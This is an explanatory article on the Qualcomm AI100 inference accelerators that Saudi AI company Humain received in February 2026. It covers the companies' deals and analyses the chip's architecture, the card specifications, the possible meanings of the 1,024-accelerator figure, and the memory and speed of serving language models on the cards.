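# Qualcomm's AI100 chips at the Saudi company Humain

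## The February 2026 delivery and the companies behind it

In February 2026 Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, received racks of AI chips from Qualcomm, an American company whose main business is mobile phone processors. The chips are AI100s, part of the Cloud AI 100 family that Qualcomm announced in 2019, and are used to run AI models that have already been trained. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the delivery on LinkedIn. According to the fullest paraphrase of his post, in *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center* (Ismail, 24 February 2026), the racks had reached Humain's data centre and were being installed, phase one would comprise 1,024 AI accelerators, and the software company Adobe had joined as the first customer.

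Amin also called the project one of Qualcomm's largest implementations anywhere. He presented the racks as a base for large-scale inference and for "edge-to-cloud hybrid AI", meant for uses where efficiency and very low latency (the delay between a request and its answer) matter. He thanked the chief executives of Qualcomm and Adobe and promised more news soon. Ismail's paraphrase does not include a price, the power draw, the exact card model or the AI models Humain plans to run. Within days, the press published figures on some of these points from other sources.

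### Training, inference and accelerators

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with the text a user types. To train the model, a computer starts with random parameters, has the model predict the next token (a short word or part of a longer one) in a great many texts, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Humain's own Arabic model, ALLaM, exists in a version with 34 billion parameters, and its training text reportedly included more than 500 billion tokens of Arabic.

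Inference happens after training, each time somebody uses the model. The parameters no longer change. The chip runs the tokens of the question through them, produces one new token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete, so an answer of 300 tokens takes roughly 300 rounds. Training a large model is one enormous job in which thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Each inference job is small but is repeated millions of times, so the cost and delay of each answer matter most. The commercial case for designing a chip only for inference is that it can leave out much of what training needs.

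An accelerator is a processor designed mainly for this kind of arithmetic, most of which is multiplying large grids of numbers, but the word can also refer to a card that holds several such processors. In its product list, Qualcomm describes the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, a card with four AI100 chips, as one "inference accelerator", so Amin's 1,024 could be a count of chips or cards.

### Humain

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain on 12 May 2025 and chairs it. Its founding owner is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. According to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), the company's task is to streamline data centre projects, buy hardware and speed up the use of AI in sectors such as energy, healthcare and finance. Humain builds data centres, sells computing as a cloud service, develops models (ALLaM is the best known)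 and sells applications built on them. It plans to have 3 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030. The industry measures data centre capacity by the electrical power available to the machines, so many figures about Humain are in megawatts.

Accounts of who owns Humain differ mostly because they were written at different times. On 28 October 2025, PIF and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, signed a non-binding term sheet under which Aramco would take a significant minority stake, according to Argaam's *Aramco to acquire minority stake in HUMAIN, PIF retains majority holding* (2025). Two days later, Bloomberg's *Middle East's AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025) treated the acquisition as done, although it did not close for another year. PIF and Aramco announced the closing on 1 November 2026, as Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026)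 reported that day. PIF now holds 51% and Aramco 49%. In return for its stake, Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus AI, computing and digital assets, according to Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). Aramco was therefore not yet a shareholder when the Qualcomm racks arrived in February 2026.

Qualcomm is one of several companies supplying Humain, and not the largest. Humain announced partnerships with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm in May 2025. Those announcements covered 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators and 500 megawatts of AMD hardware, according to Ferreira's *Qualcomm's 2019-vintage AI100 chip finally scores a major deployment*. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X processors were serving customers in Saudi Arabia by September 2026, and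 that AMD, Cisco and Humain planned to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027. In October the Nvidia deal grew by 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. The chip company Groq also uses its own hardware in a Humain data centre to run a worldwide inference service, according to Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter.

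### Qualcomm

Qualcomm's Snapdragon processors run phones and, more recently, laptops. The company is newer to data centres, where Nvidia and AMD hold most of the market. In *Qualcomm ships rack-scale AI systems built on 2019 AI 100 chip*, Li interpreted the February shipments as a renewed push into that market and cited an analyst who saw structural barriers to it.

In October 2025 Qualcomm announced two successors to the AI100: the AI200, due in 2026, and the AI250, due in 2027. It sells both as whole racks. In June 2026 it added an AI300, promised new accelerators every year, and put all three under a new brand name, Dragonfly (Qualcomm, 2026). That same month it announced that Meta would use several generations of its data centre CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators (Qualcomm, 2026). Amazon followed in September with a $4 billion deal, according to *Qualcomm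 signs $4 billion "multi-generational" data center and AI deal with AWS* (Hale, 2026). Humain's racks arrived before the June announcements and the Amazon deal, when any large customer was very useful to Qualcomm as a reference.

### From the memorandum to the racks

Qualcomm and Humain signed their first agreement, a memorandum of understanding, in the week of Humain's launch, during President Trump's visit to Riyadh (Qualcomm, 2025). They said they intended to build data centres in Saudi Arabia for inference, use Qualcomm CPUs and AI hardware in Humain's cloud, and run ALLaM on devices with Qualcomm processors. They also agreed with the Saudi communications ministry to set up a semiconductor design centre. The announcement includes no quantities, delivery dates or data centre chip names.

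Qualcomm (2025) gave the first quantity in October, announcing ahead of the Future Investment Initiative, an annual conference in Riyadh, that Humain was "targeting 200 megawatts starting in 2026" of AI200 and AI250 racks. MEA Tech Watch's *HUMAIN and Qualcomm Partner to Build World's First Edge-to-Cloud Hybrid AI Infrastructure* (2025) is datelined 28 October, the same day as the Aramco term sheet. The October wording gives 2026 as the start of the roll-out but no end date, and it does not mention the AI100.

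In November Qualcomm (2025) announced an AI Engineering Center at Humain's premises in Riyadh, separate from the semiconductor design centre announced in May and due to open in December. The center's engineers were to get AI models running on Qualcomm's hardware, help customers and train staff, in support of the 200 megawatts. The companies now described the hardware a little more loosely, as Qualcomm's "Cloud AI" products "including" the AI200 and AI250. The AI100 also carries the Cloud AI name, so the November wording could include it, unlike October's. That may be reading too much into a press release.

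Adobe (2025) announced in the same month that it would be Humain's first global AI data centre customer and that it intended to use Humain's data centres for part of Firefly Foundry, its service for custom generative models. Humain and Qualcomm planned to run image and video generation on AI200 and AI250 racks to support the partnership.

The February delivery consisted of AI100s, an older chip than any the companies had named in the autumn. Neither of those newer chips was due yet, so using existing hardware for a first phase is not strange in itself. But the delivery and the 200-megawatt plan therefore concern different products, and much of the coverage conflated the two.

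Adobe's workloads took longer to arrive. On 31 August 2026, Qualcomm's *Adobe Becomes First Global Software Company to Migrate AI Workloads onto HUMAIN* (2026) still described the move as upcoming ("will become"), but Middle East AI News reported in September that Adobe's regional data captioning was already running in Saudi Arabia. Both name Dragonfly accelerators as the hardware. Qualcomm uses that brand for the AI200 and its successors but still lists the AI100 Ultra under the Cloud AI name, so it is unclear whether Adobe's first workload uses the racks delivered in February.

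### Edge-to-cloud hybrid AI

The phrase goes back to May 2025, when the two companies wrote of "cloud-to-edge hybrid AI". The "edge" is the user's device and the "cloud" is the data centre. Suppose an employee in Riyadh uses a laptop to correct the grammar of a short email in Arabic. A small model on the laptop's own processor can do that at once, with no network connection, and the email never leaves the machine. If the employee then asks for a comparison of forty long contracts, the task needs a bigger model and more memory than the laptop has. The laptop sends that request to a data centre and shows the answer in the same window, so the employee need not know which machine did the work.

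The operator has no data-centre costs for requests the laptop handles, and the user gets faster, more private answers to easy requests. The difficult part is the routing software, which has to predict in advance whether a request is easy. Sending too many requests to the data centre eliminates the savings, while keeping too many on the laptop leaves hard questions to a small model.

Humain showed its first laptop, the Horizon Pro, at a Qualcomm event in Hawaii in September 2025. According to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*, it runs ALLaM on the laptop's Snapdragon processor, and every new Humain employee receives one of the company's AI PCs. A successor, the Horizon Ultra, followed at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh on 31 August 2026. Qualcomm (2026) said businesses could buy it from 20 September. It runs Microsoft Windows for now, with Humain's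 own operating system due in 2027. It runs AI models locally and uses the cloud when a task needs more computing power.

Humain also has the racks for the data centre half, but there is much less evidence of a link between the two halves. When Qualcomm launched the Horizon Ultra, it did not identify the data centre that handles requests the laptop passes on, the chips in that data centre, or the rule for deciding which requests to send there. The October 2025 phrase "world's first fully optimized edge-to-cloud hybrid AI" described a future service, and the closest product on sale is a laptop that can also use the cloud, as most laptops can. Amin's talk of delivering "edge intelligence" from these racks is similarly imprecise, since racks in a data centre are the cloud end of the arrangement. They can shorten delays for Saudi users who would otherwise depend on a data centre abroad, but any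 local data centre could do that, with or without a matching laptop.

### What reporters added to Amin's post

Entarabi's *Humain Launches a New Path for Its Integrated Data Centers* quotes Amin at some length. It agrees with Ismail on the 1,024 accelerators, on Adobe and on "one of Qualcomm's largest" deployments, so those points are probably reliable as a record of what Amin claimed. The quotations read as if they had been translated into Arabic and back into English, and one is badly garbled, with Amin announcing the "handover of Humain's data centers to Qualcomm". Ismail describes a delivery from Qualcomm to Humain's data centre, which fits the rest of the story.

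Ferreira wrote that this was the AI100's first deployment at scale "as far as we could tell", which means only that Ferreira had not found an earlier one. Amin's claim was weaker. The two are compatible, since one of a company's largest deployments need not be very large if it has had few. Ferreira also wrote 1,024 "systems" in the headline but "chips" in the text, while Amin wrote of accelerators. A system in this trade is normally a whole server with several cards in it, so the headline, taken literally, would make the order several times larger.

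The figure of 200 megawatts in 2026 dates back to October 2025, when Middle East AI News changed Qualcomm's "starting in 2026" to 200 megawatts "during 2026". In February the newsletter applied the same figure and year to the data centre receiving the AI100 racks. EnterpriseAM's *Humain rolls out Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 racks in new data center* (2026) repeated it the day after Ismail's report and credited the newsletter, so the two are a single source. By September the newsletter gave the target as "by the end of the year". Neither Ismail nor Entarabi reports any such number from Amin. The figure cannot describe phase one, because 200 megawatts across 1,024 accelerators would be nearly 200 kilowatts each.

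The link to the Cloud AI 100 Ultra also comes from Middle East AI News. Its February report listed the card's specifications among the key facts about the new data centre but didn't quite say that Humain had bought it. In September it stated outright that the facility "was built around" the Ultra. This is a reasonable guess, because the Ultra is the version that Qualcomm markets for large language models, but Amin specified only the AI100 in the accounts by Ismail and Entarabi.

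## The AI100 chip and what 1,024 of them amount to

Amin's 1,024 "accelerators" could be single AI100 chips, cards with four of those chips each, or whole servers of them. The total number of chips therefore differs by a factor of up to 32, depending on which is meant.

### Inside one chip

The AI100 is a system-on-chip (SoC), a single piece of silicon with its own processors, working memory and outside connections. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Qualcomm's Data Center Inference Accelerator* describes 16 identical "AI cores" on a 7-nanometre chip, with no other specialised computing parts. Karam Chata of Qualcomm's engineering team said the company adapted the cores from its mobile chips and raised their performance for heavier work.

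Each core has three kinds of computing unit, according to Qualcomm's developer documentation, *Architecture*. The tensor unit multiplies grids of numbers, which is most of the work. The vector unit applies one simple operation to a whole row of numbers, for steps between these multiplications such as rescaling the results. The scalar processor works on single numbers and runs the controlling program. All three share a 1 MB cache, and the tensor and vector units also have 8 MB of scratch memory, which holds only what the program puts there. That makes 9 MB per core and 144 MB per chip, the figure on Qualcomm's specification sheets.

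A model consists of many layers, each of which multiplies the numbers coming out of the previous layer by its own parameters. The chip runs a layer roughly as follows:

1. The layer's parameters start out in memory chips beside the SoC. These hold up to 32 GB and are of a low-power type, LPDDR4X, that is common in phones.
2. Each core copies its share of the parameters over an on-chip network into its scratch memory.
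3. The tensor unit multiplies them by the incoming numbers and adds up the products.
4. The vector unit does whatever the layer still needs, for example setting all negative results to zero.
5. The cores exchange results over a second network, which can deliver the same data to several cores at once, and then go on to the next layer.

After the last layer, the output goes to the server over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards. A third on-chip network is only for start-up and configuration.

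On most processors with several cores, the hardware keeps the cores' copies of the same data in agreement. The AI100 has no circuitry for this. *Hot Chips 2021 Live Blog* (Cutress, 2021) reports Qualcomm's explanation at the annual processor design conference that the compiler does it instead. The compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, has to plan the movement of data in advance. This is reasonable for neural networks because they repeat much the same sequence of multiplications every time. Leaving the work to the compiler keeps the hardware simple and saves power, but it also makes the chip's performance depend heavily on Qualcomm's software.

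The large scratch memory makes most sense for the models of 2019. According to Cutress's notes, the aim was to store all of a model's parameters on the chip itself. WikiChip Fuse estimates that the memory has room for about 150 million 8-bit parameters. ResNet-50, an image classifier that chipmakers often use as a benchmark, has about 26 million and fits easily. The 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM is more than 200 times too big, so its parameters have to stay in the LPDDR4X, and the chips must read them again for each round of new tokens.

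The connection to that memory is narrow by data centre standards. It has four 64-bit channels, so it moves 32 bytes per transfer. At 4.266 billion transfers a second, that comes to 136.5 GB/s, which Qualcomm rounds to 137.

### Peak speed and clock speed

Chipmakers advertise accelerators by their peak speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. The basic step is a multiply-add: multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. By convention it counts as two operations. An AI100 core can do 8,192 multiply-adds on 8-bit integers in each tick of its clock, so the whole chip does

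16 cores × 8,192 multiply-adds × 2 = 262,144 operations per tick.

Multiplying this by the clock speed gives the peak. Qualcomm doesn't list clock speeds in its specification tables, but WikiChip Fuse worked backwards from the 400 TOPS that Qualcomm advertised for its early card and got a clock speed of about 1.5 GHz, or 1.5 billion ticks a second.

The same method shows that the Ultra's chips run much more slowly than the chip on the Pro, a card with a single AI100. Qualcomm's documentation lists the Pro at 375 TOPS, which implies 1.43 GHz. The Ultra's 870 TOPS come from four chips, and dividing each chip's 217.5 TOPS by 262,144 gives about 0.83 GHz. These estimates assume that the tensor units alone produce the advertised peak. If Qualcomm also counted the vector units, every clock speed would be about 6% lower, but the ratio between the cards would stay the same.

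Power is the likely reason. The Pro has a thermal design power (TDP, the heat its cooling must handle) of 75 watts for one chip. The Ultra has 150 watts for four, or 37.5 watts each, which must also cover the memory and a PCIe switch. A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, and power rises with the clock speed and with the square of the voltage, so each further gain in speed takes more power than the last. According to WikiChip Fuse, Qualcomm's figures from Hot Chips were about 150 TOPS at 12 watts and 363 TOPS at just under 70 watts, or 2.4 times the speed for nearly six times the power. Cutress noted that the chip adjusts its clock and voltage to a power limit in its firmware, so Qualcomm can use the same chip in very different cards.

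Another card, the AI 80 Ultra (Qualcomm also writes 080), supports this explanation. Like the AI100 Ultra, it has four chips and a TDP of 150 watts, but only eight working cores per chip. At the same clock speed, it would have half the AI100 Ultra's peak speed, but Qualcomm lists 618 TOPS, about 71%, which implies a clock speed of 1.18 GHz. Each core can run faster because half as many share the same power.

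Qualcomm's two specification tables give different TOPS figures for the one-chip cards. The product page, *Cloud AI 100 Ultra*, lists 400 TOPS for the Pro and 350 for the Standard, a slightly cut-down version with 14 cores. The documentation lists 375 and 325. Both of the higher figures imply a clock speed of 1.53 GHz, and the lower ones imply 1.43 and 1.42 GHz, so the tables are probably based on different clock speeds for the same hardware. Both tables list 870 TOPS for the Ultra.

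When a model writes an answer for one user, the chip's speed depends on its memory rather than its peak computing rate. To reach 375 TOPS, a Pro would have to do about 2,700 operations on every byte it reads from its LPDDR4X. Writing the answer takes only about two operations per parameter, so most of the multipliers are idle and the Ultra's slow clock has little effect. The Ultra has four times the Pro's memory bandwidth and only twice its TDP. At launch, Qualcomm promised "up to four times the performance of the previous generation", which matches the gain in bandwidth. Peak integer speed is only about 2.3 times the Pro's.

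### The three cards and their dates

Qualcomm (2019) announced the Cloud AI 100 on 9 April 2019. The chip was the company's second attempt at the data centre market, after the Centriq 2400, a server processor it had launched about two years earlier and abandoned within a year. In September 2020, Qualcomm (2020) said it was shipping the AI100 to selected customers and expected commercial products in the first half of 2021. The first versions ranged from 15 to 75 watts. AnandTech's *Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Now Sampling* described the main targets as edge-inference jobs in industry and commerce.

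By 2021 the server maker Gigabyte was offering a machine with 16 of the cards, according to WikiChip Fuse. Ferreira says the AI100 has been available as a drop-in card "since mid-2023", but that date is about two years too late. Qualcomm did not introduce the Ultra, a card for generative AI and large language models, until November 2023.

The specifications below are those in Qualcomm's developer documentation, and the clock speeds follow from the calculation above.

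| | AI100 Standard | AI100 Pro | AI100 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 2019 (as a family) | April 2019 (as a family) | November 2023 |
| AI100 chips | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| AI cores | 14 | 16 | 64 |
| Memory (LPDDR4X) | 16 GB | 32 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 137 GB/s | 137 GB/s | 548 GB/s |
| On-chip memory | 126 MB | 144 MB | 576 MB |
| Peak, 8-bit integers | 325 TOPS | 375 TOPS | 870 TOPS |
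| Peak, 16-bit floating point | 110 TFLOPS | 125 TFLOPS | 290 TFLOPS |
| Implied clock (8-bit) | 1.42 GHz | 1.43 GHz | 0.83 GHz |
| TDP | 75 W | 75 W | 150 W |

The Ultra has exactly four times the Pro's cores, memory, bandwidth and on-chip memory. Qualcomm may have revised the silicon since, but the Ultra is essentially four AI100s on one board. It is therefore fair to call Humain's hardware a 2019 design, even if the cards date from 2023 or later.

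The Ultra's 128 GB is also divided, with 32 GB on each of its four chips, which are connected through the PCIe switch. *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* (2025), a comparison of the Ultra with Nvidia's data centre processors, explains that an operator can give the four chips separate jobs or combine them on a larger one. When combined, the chips have to pass intermediate results through the switch, over links much slower than the memory.

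### Which card Humain received

Neither Humain nor Qualcomm has named the card in its public statements about the delivery. On Qualcomm's earnings call of 4 February 2026, about three weeks before Ismail's report, chief executive Cristiano Amon said of Humain, "We have started shipping", but did not specify a product or quantity (transcript in Qualcomm, 2026).

The "Dragonfly" label in Qualcomm's *Adobe Becomes First Global Software Company to Migrate AI Workloads* (2026) may include the AI100. Qualcomm's current product list, *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale*, describes the Cloud AI SDK, the AI100's software kit, as a tool for "Dragonfly AI accelerators", so the company seems to use the brand loosely.

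The case for the Ultra is circumstantial but decent. It is the only AI100 card on that list, and Qualcomm designed it for language models. The 34-billion-parameter ALLaM needs about 34 GB at one byte per parameter, slightly more memory than a Pro has. Other buyers have also moved to the Ultra. Cirrascale, an American cloud provider, offered the Pro at first and had Ultras by June 2025. But the product page still carries specifications for the Pro, the Standard and two AI 80 cards, so the Ultra was not the only possibility.

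"AI100" in a press statement may be a family name for a card with a different label, as an earlier sale in the Gulf suggests. Core42, a cloud company in Abu Dhabi, runs an AI service called Compass. Qualcomm's *G42's Core42 Launches Compass 2.0* (2024), the launch announcement from July 2024, named the AI100 Ultra as the hardware. Three months later, Qualcomm (2024) wrote in a developer post that the open models on Compass 2.3 ran in Core42's UAE data centres on the "purpose-built" AI 080 Ultra, the version with half the cores. In another post that month, Qualcomm (2024) described the AI100 Ultra as available at Core42's "global datacenter", so Core42 may have had both. If Humain has AI 080 Ultras, the memory, bandwidth and TDP are the same as for the AI100 Ultra, but the peak speed is 29% lower.

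### Three readings of 1,024

The totals below assume Ultra cards throughout. For the server reading, they also assume eight cards per server.

| If an "accelerator" is | Ultra cards | AI100 chips | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak, 8-bit integers | TDP of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One card | 1,024 | 4,096 | 131 TB | 561 TB/s | 891,000 TOPS | 154 kW |
| One chip | 256 | 1,024 | 33 TB | 140 TB/s | 223,000 TOPS | 38 kW |
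| One eight-card server | 8,192 | 32,768 | 1,049 TB | 4,489 TB/s | 7.1 million TOPS | 1.2 MW |

The first reading is the most likely, mainly because of how Qualcomm uses the word "accelerator". In its developer post about Core42, it wrote that four accelerators can work as one large accelerator with 512 GB of memory. That is 128 GB each, the memory of a whole four-chip card. The post also describes a server with sixteen accelerators and over 2 TB of memory, which again fits only if each accelerator is a card. In its documentation, Qualcomm calls the single chip an SoC.

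AWS's *Amazon EC2 DL2q Instances* lists "8 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators" with 16 GiB each. Those are Standard cards, which have one chip each, so Amazon's usage does little to show whether "AI 100" refers to a card or a chip.

The main evidence that the 1,024 figure counts chips is Ferreira's text, but people often say "chip" when they mean a card. The only evidence that it counts servers is Ferreira's headline.

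Amin spoke of racks in the plural, which is weak evidence that the 1,024 are cards rather than chips. Qualcomm says that sixteen four-chip cards fit in a 2U server, which is about 9 cm high, and WikiChip Fuse's figures for Gigabyte's machine work out at about 19 such servers per rack. If the 1,024 are cards, they would fill 64 servers in three or four racks. If they are chips, they would make up 256 cards, which would fit in a single rack. The plural favours cards only slightly, because operators can leave racks half empty and often do when the cooling can't cope with full ones. The cards in a full rack at this density would draw about 46 kW.

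Qualcomm's finances don't show how large the Humain shipment was. Qualcomm had just reported revenue of $12.3 billion for a single quarter when Amon said on the February call that he expected data centre revenue to "start showing" in 2027. At an assumed $10,000 per card, even 8,192 cards would bring in only about $82 million, less than 1% of that quarter's revenue, so his forecast doesn't imply that the shipment was tiny.

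The 131 TB total assumes that the 1,024 units are cards rather than single chips, and that the cards are Ultras. Both assumptions are probable, but neither company has confirmed either. If Humain received one-chip Pro cards instead, the total would be 33 TB of memory and 77 kW. About three and a half of Qualcomm's newer AI200 racks have 131 TB of memory.

The TDP figures cover only the cards, but each server also has general-purpose processors, ordinary memory, network hardware and fans. Gigabyte's machine has two AMD server processors for its 16 cards. Amazon's has Intel Xeon processors and 768 GiB of system memory for eight accelerators, six times the memory on the accelerators. If the rest of each server draws 800 watts, housing 1,024 cards in 64 servers of 16 adds about 51 kW to the cards' 154 kW, while housing them in 128 servers of eight adds about 102 kW. If cooling and electrical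 losses then add 30%, the whole installation draws roughly 270 to 330 kW. The 800 watts and the 30% are only plausible round numbers, and the cards may draw well below their TDP in normal use, but a few hundred kilowatts is probably the right order of magnitude for phase one.

### Earlier users of the AI100

Ferreira thinks this was the AI100's first deployment at scale, and Amin thinks it was one of Qualcomm's largest. Whether they are right depends on how many chips Qualcomm's several earlier customers had, and almost none of them published a number.

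Amazon is the best-known buyer. Its cloud division, AWS (2023), made a type of rented server called DL2q generally available on 15 November 2023. Each server has eight AI100 Standard cards with 128 GiB of accelerator memory in total, about as much as a single Ultra. AWS called it the first use of Qualcomm's AI technology in the public cloud. But according to AIwire's *Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Now Available in the Cirrascale AI Innovation Cloud* (2023), Cirrascale had opened its own AI100 service the day before, so AWS may not have been first. Neither company disclosed how many cards it had installed.

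Cirrascale's customers could rent one to eight Pro cards at a time, according to Qualcomm's *Introduction* to its developer documentation. In *Accelerating AI Innovation with Qualcomm and Cirrascale*, Stephenson (2025) described a newer inference service that runs on Ultras. TensorOpera, another cloud company, was also offering the Ultra by October 2024. None of this gives a total number of cards, because the size of a rental doesn't show how many cards a provider has.

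The closest precedent is Core42's use of the AI100. Zawya reported that Core42's parent, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, chose the chip for a cloud platform called Condor AI, and a Core42 executive endorsed the Ultra at its launch in November 2023. By October 2024 Compass, a commercial service for businesses, was using Qualcomm inference cards to serve versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with image generators and other open models. The service was running in a Gulf state more than a year before Humain's racks arrived. Core42 still lists the AI100 Ultra among its hardware, next to processors from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras.

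Qualcomm published one usage figure for Compass, about 150 billion tokens between its trial launch in January 2024 and July of that year. That is a substantial average of around 9,500 tokens a second. The total can't be converted into a number of cards because it covers the whole platform, and Qualcomm didn't say how much of the work ran on its own hardware.

*Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* gives the only exact count for another user, reporting eight AI100 Ultra cards in a single server at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. If Humain's 1,024 accelerators are also Ultra cards, it received 128 times as many.

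"First" is hard to defend because companies had been selling access to AI100s for more than two years. "First major" could still be true if Amazon, Cirrascale and Core42 each had only a few hundred cards. On the February call, Amon gave Ferreira some support by describing Humain as the only publicly announced data centre customer, although Qualcomm had announced Core42 in 2024. Amon may have meant only the new generation of products, or may not have thought the earlier customers worth counting.

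Amin's wording is the safest. Humain's 1,024 chips are far above the only other published count, and an order of that size could easily be among the largest for a product with so few known buyers. But Amin didn't say which deployments the comparison included, and Qualcomm has not published a list.

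## Loading and serving a language model on the cards

An operator who wants to run a language model first has to fit it into the cards' memory. The model's parameters, also called weights, take up most of the space, and each open conversation needs some working memory as well:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + conversations × working memory for each

Developers usually publish models with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters (32B) takes 64 GB, half the memory of an AI100 Ultra, the card Humain probably has. A 70B model takes 140 GB, more than the card's 128 GB.

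### Compressing the weights

The usual remedy is quantisation, or storing each weight in fewer bits. Qualcomm mainly uses MXFP6, one of a family of formats it created with AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. The compiler divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one 8-bit scale factor per block. The scale factor sets the overall size of the values in the block, so each weight needs only 6 bits to store its value relative to that scale. The average is (32 × 6 + 8) ÷ 32 = 6.25 bits per weight, 61% less than 16 bits. Qualcomm (2024) reported the same saving in a developer post that January.

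The table shows the memory for the weights alone.

| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | MXFP6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 64 GB | 32 GB | 25 GB |
| 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 55 GB |
| 90B | 180 GB | 90 GB | 70 GB |
| 100B | 200 GB | 100 GB | 78 GB |
| 175B | 350 GB | 175 GB | 137 GB |

After the chip reads the compressed weights, its vector unit expands them back to 16 bits for the multiplication. MXFP6 therefore saves memory and reading time but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. For a model served this way, the Ultra's relevant peak speed is 290 TFLOPS at 16 bits, not the better-known 870 TOPS for 8-bit integers. Qualcomm claims that the format doesn't lower accuracy, but the tables in its post list only speeds.

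### Working memory for conversations

As a model reads a token, most of its layers calculate two sets of numbers, keys and values, that the model uses when processing later tokens. The chip keeps them in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each with eight sets of 128 keys and 128 values, so it stores 163,840 numbers per token, or 0.33 MB at 16 bits each. A conversation of 8,000 tokens, about 6,000 English words, needs 2.6 GB.

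Storing this model's weights in MXFP6 leaves about 73 GB of an Ultra's memory free, enough for about 28 such conversations, or about 54 if the operator also stores the cache in MXINT8, a related 8-bit format. Newer designs need less cache per token. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 64 KiB per token, a fifth of Llama's figure, for a model derived from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Only 16 of that model's 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the conversation.

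### 32B or 100B?

Ferreira wrote, without giving a source, that the Ultra can "reportedly" run only models of up to 32B parameters. When Qualcomm launched the card, it said that one card could run a 100B model and two could run a 175B model. Both claims are consistent with the table if the weights are compressed to 8 bits or MXFP6. At 16 bits, the limit for one card is just under 64B. Qualcomm's claims don't cover how fast the models run or how many people can use them at once.

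A single Ultra can run models larger than the claimed 32B ceiling. In *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters*, a team from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) reported running two 70B models and Meta's 90B Llama 3.2 Vision on one card. They must have compressed the weights, because even the 70B models would not have fitted at 16 bits.

The 32B figure probably came from the same paper, which describes the card as compelling for saving energy, "particularly for models under 32B parameters". The phrase refers to where the card compares best with its rivals, since both 70B models had been slightly less energy-efficient on it than on an Nvidia processor. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for a limit on model size. But a reporter could also have calculated 32B from the memory capacity, since 128 GB can hold 32B parameters at 4 bytes each, and one chip's 32 GB can hold the same number at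 1 byte each.

Ferreira is right on the broader point that the best current models are far bigger. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters. In MXFP6, its weights alone would need about 1,875 GB, or 15 Ultras.

### Speed for one user

For each new token, the chips reread all the weights of an ordinary model, plus the conversation's KV cache. With 55 GB of weights for a 70B model in MXFP6 and the Ultra's 548 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the limit for one user is

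548 ÷ 55 ≈ 10 tokens a second.

A full 8,000-token conversation lowers the speed to about 9.6 tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, so it would do for a simple chat. But it is very slow for a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer. At that speed, 5,000 tokens would take more than eight minutes.

Qualcomm's measurements are consistent with this limit. Qualcomm (2024) reported in April that a server with 16 Ultras generated a total of more than 110 tokens a second on a 70B Llama model when each copy of the model served one conversation. That is about 7 tokens a second per card, or 70% of the limit.

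Smaller models were further from the limit at first. For Llama 2 7B in MXFP6, reading the weights would limit an Ultra to about 104 tokens a second, but Qualcomm measured 44 in January 2024. Compression left the chips with 61% less to read, which in theory could have made the model more than 2.5 times as fast, but it ran only 1.65 times as fast. By April the company reported about 84 tokens a second per card for a 7B Llama model, with longer texts than in January. Better software had probably closed most of the gap.

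### Serving many users at once

With batching, the chips can read a weight once and use it for many conversations before moving on to the next. In Qualcomm's April test, the 70B model produced more than 5,700 tokens a second across the server with batches of 64 conversations, or about 356 per card. This was roughly 50 times the total for single conversations. At the same rate, 1,024 Ultras would produce about 365,000 tokens a second. Batching doesn't speed up any individual user's answer, because everyone in the batch still waits for the chips to read all the weights.

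Each conversation also has its own KV cache, and batching doesn't reduce the time needed to read these caches. When Qualcomm lengthened both input and output from 128 tokens to 2,048, total throughput fell by 39% for the 70B model and 84% for the 7B model. The early 7B Llama models don't share keys and values between parts of a layer, so they store about 0.52 MB per token, more than the 70B model does, which would explain the larger drop.

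Arithmetic speed also limits how many conversations the card can serve at once. With a 70B model in MXFP6, the Ultra can do the multiplications for about 200 conversations in the time it takes to read the weights once. The real number is lower because this assumes peak speed. Memory usually runs out first, since somewhere between 28 and 54 conversations of 8,000 tokens each fill the card.

When the model reads a user's prompt, it can process all the tokens together, which it can't do when writing an answer. In *Disaggregated LLM Serving on AI Accelerators*, a December 2025 Qualcomm demonstration on the Ultra, Tindall described the reading stage as limited by computing speed and the writing stage as limited by memory. The Ultra's slow clock therefore lengthens the reading stage. An 8,000-token prompt, such as a long pasted document, requires about 2 × 70 billion × 8,000 operations on a 70B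 model. That takes the whole card almost four seconds even at its peak speed, and the user waits at least that long for the first word.

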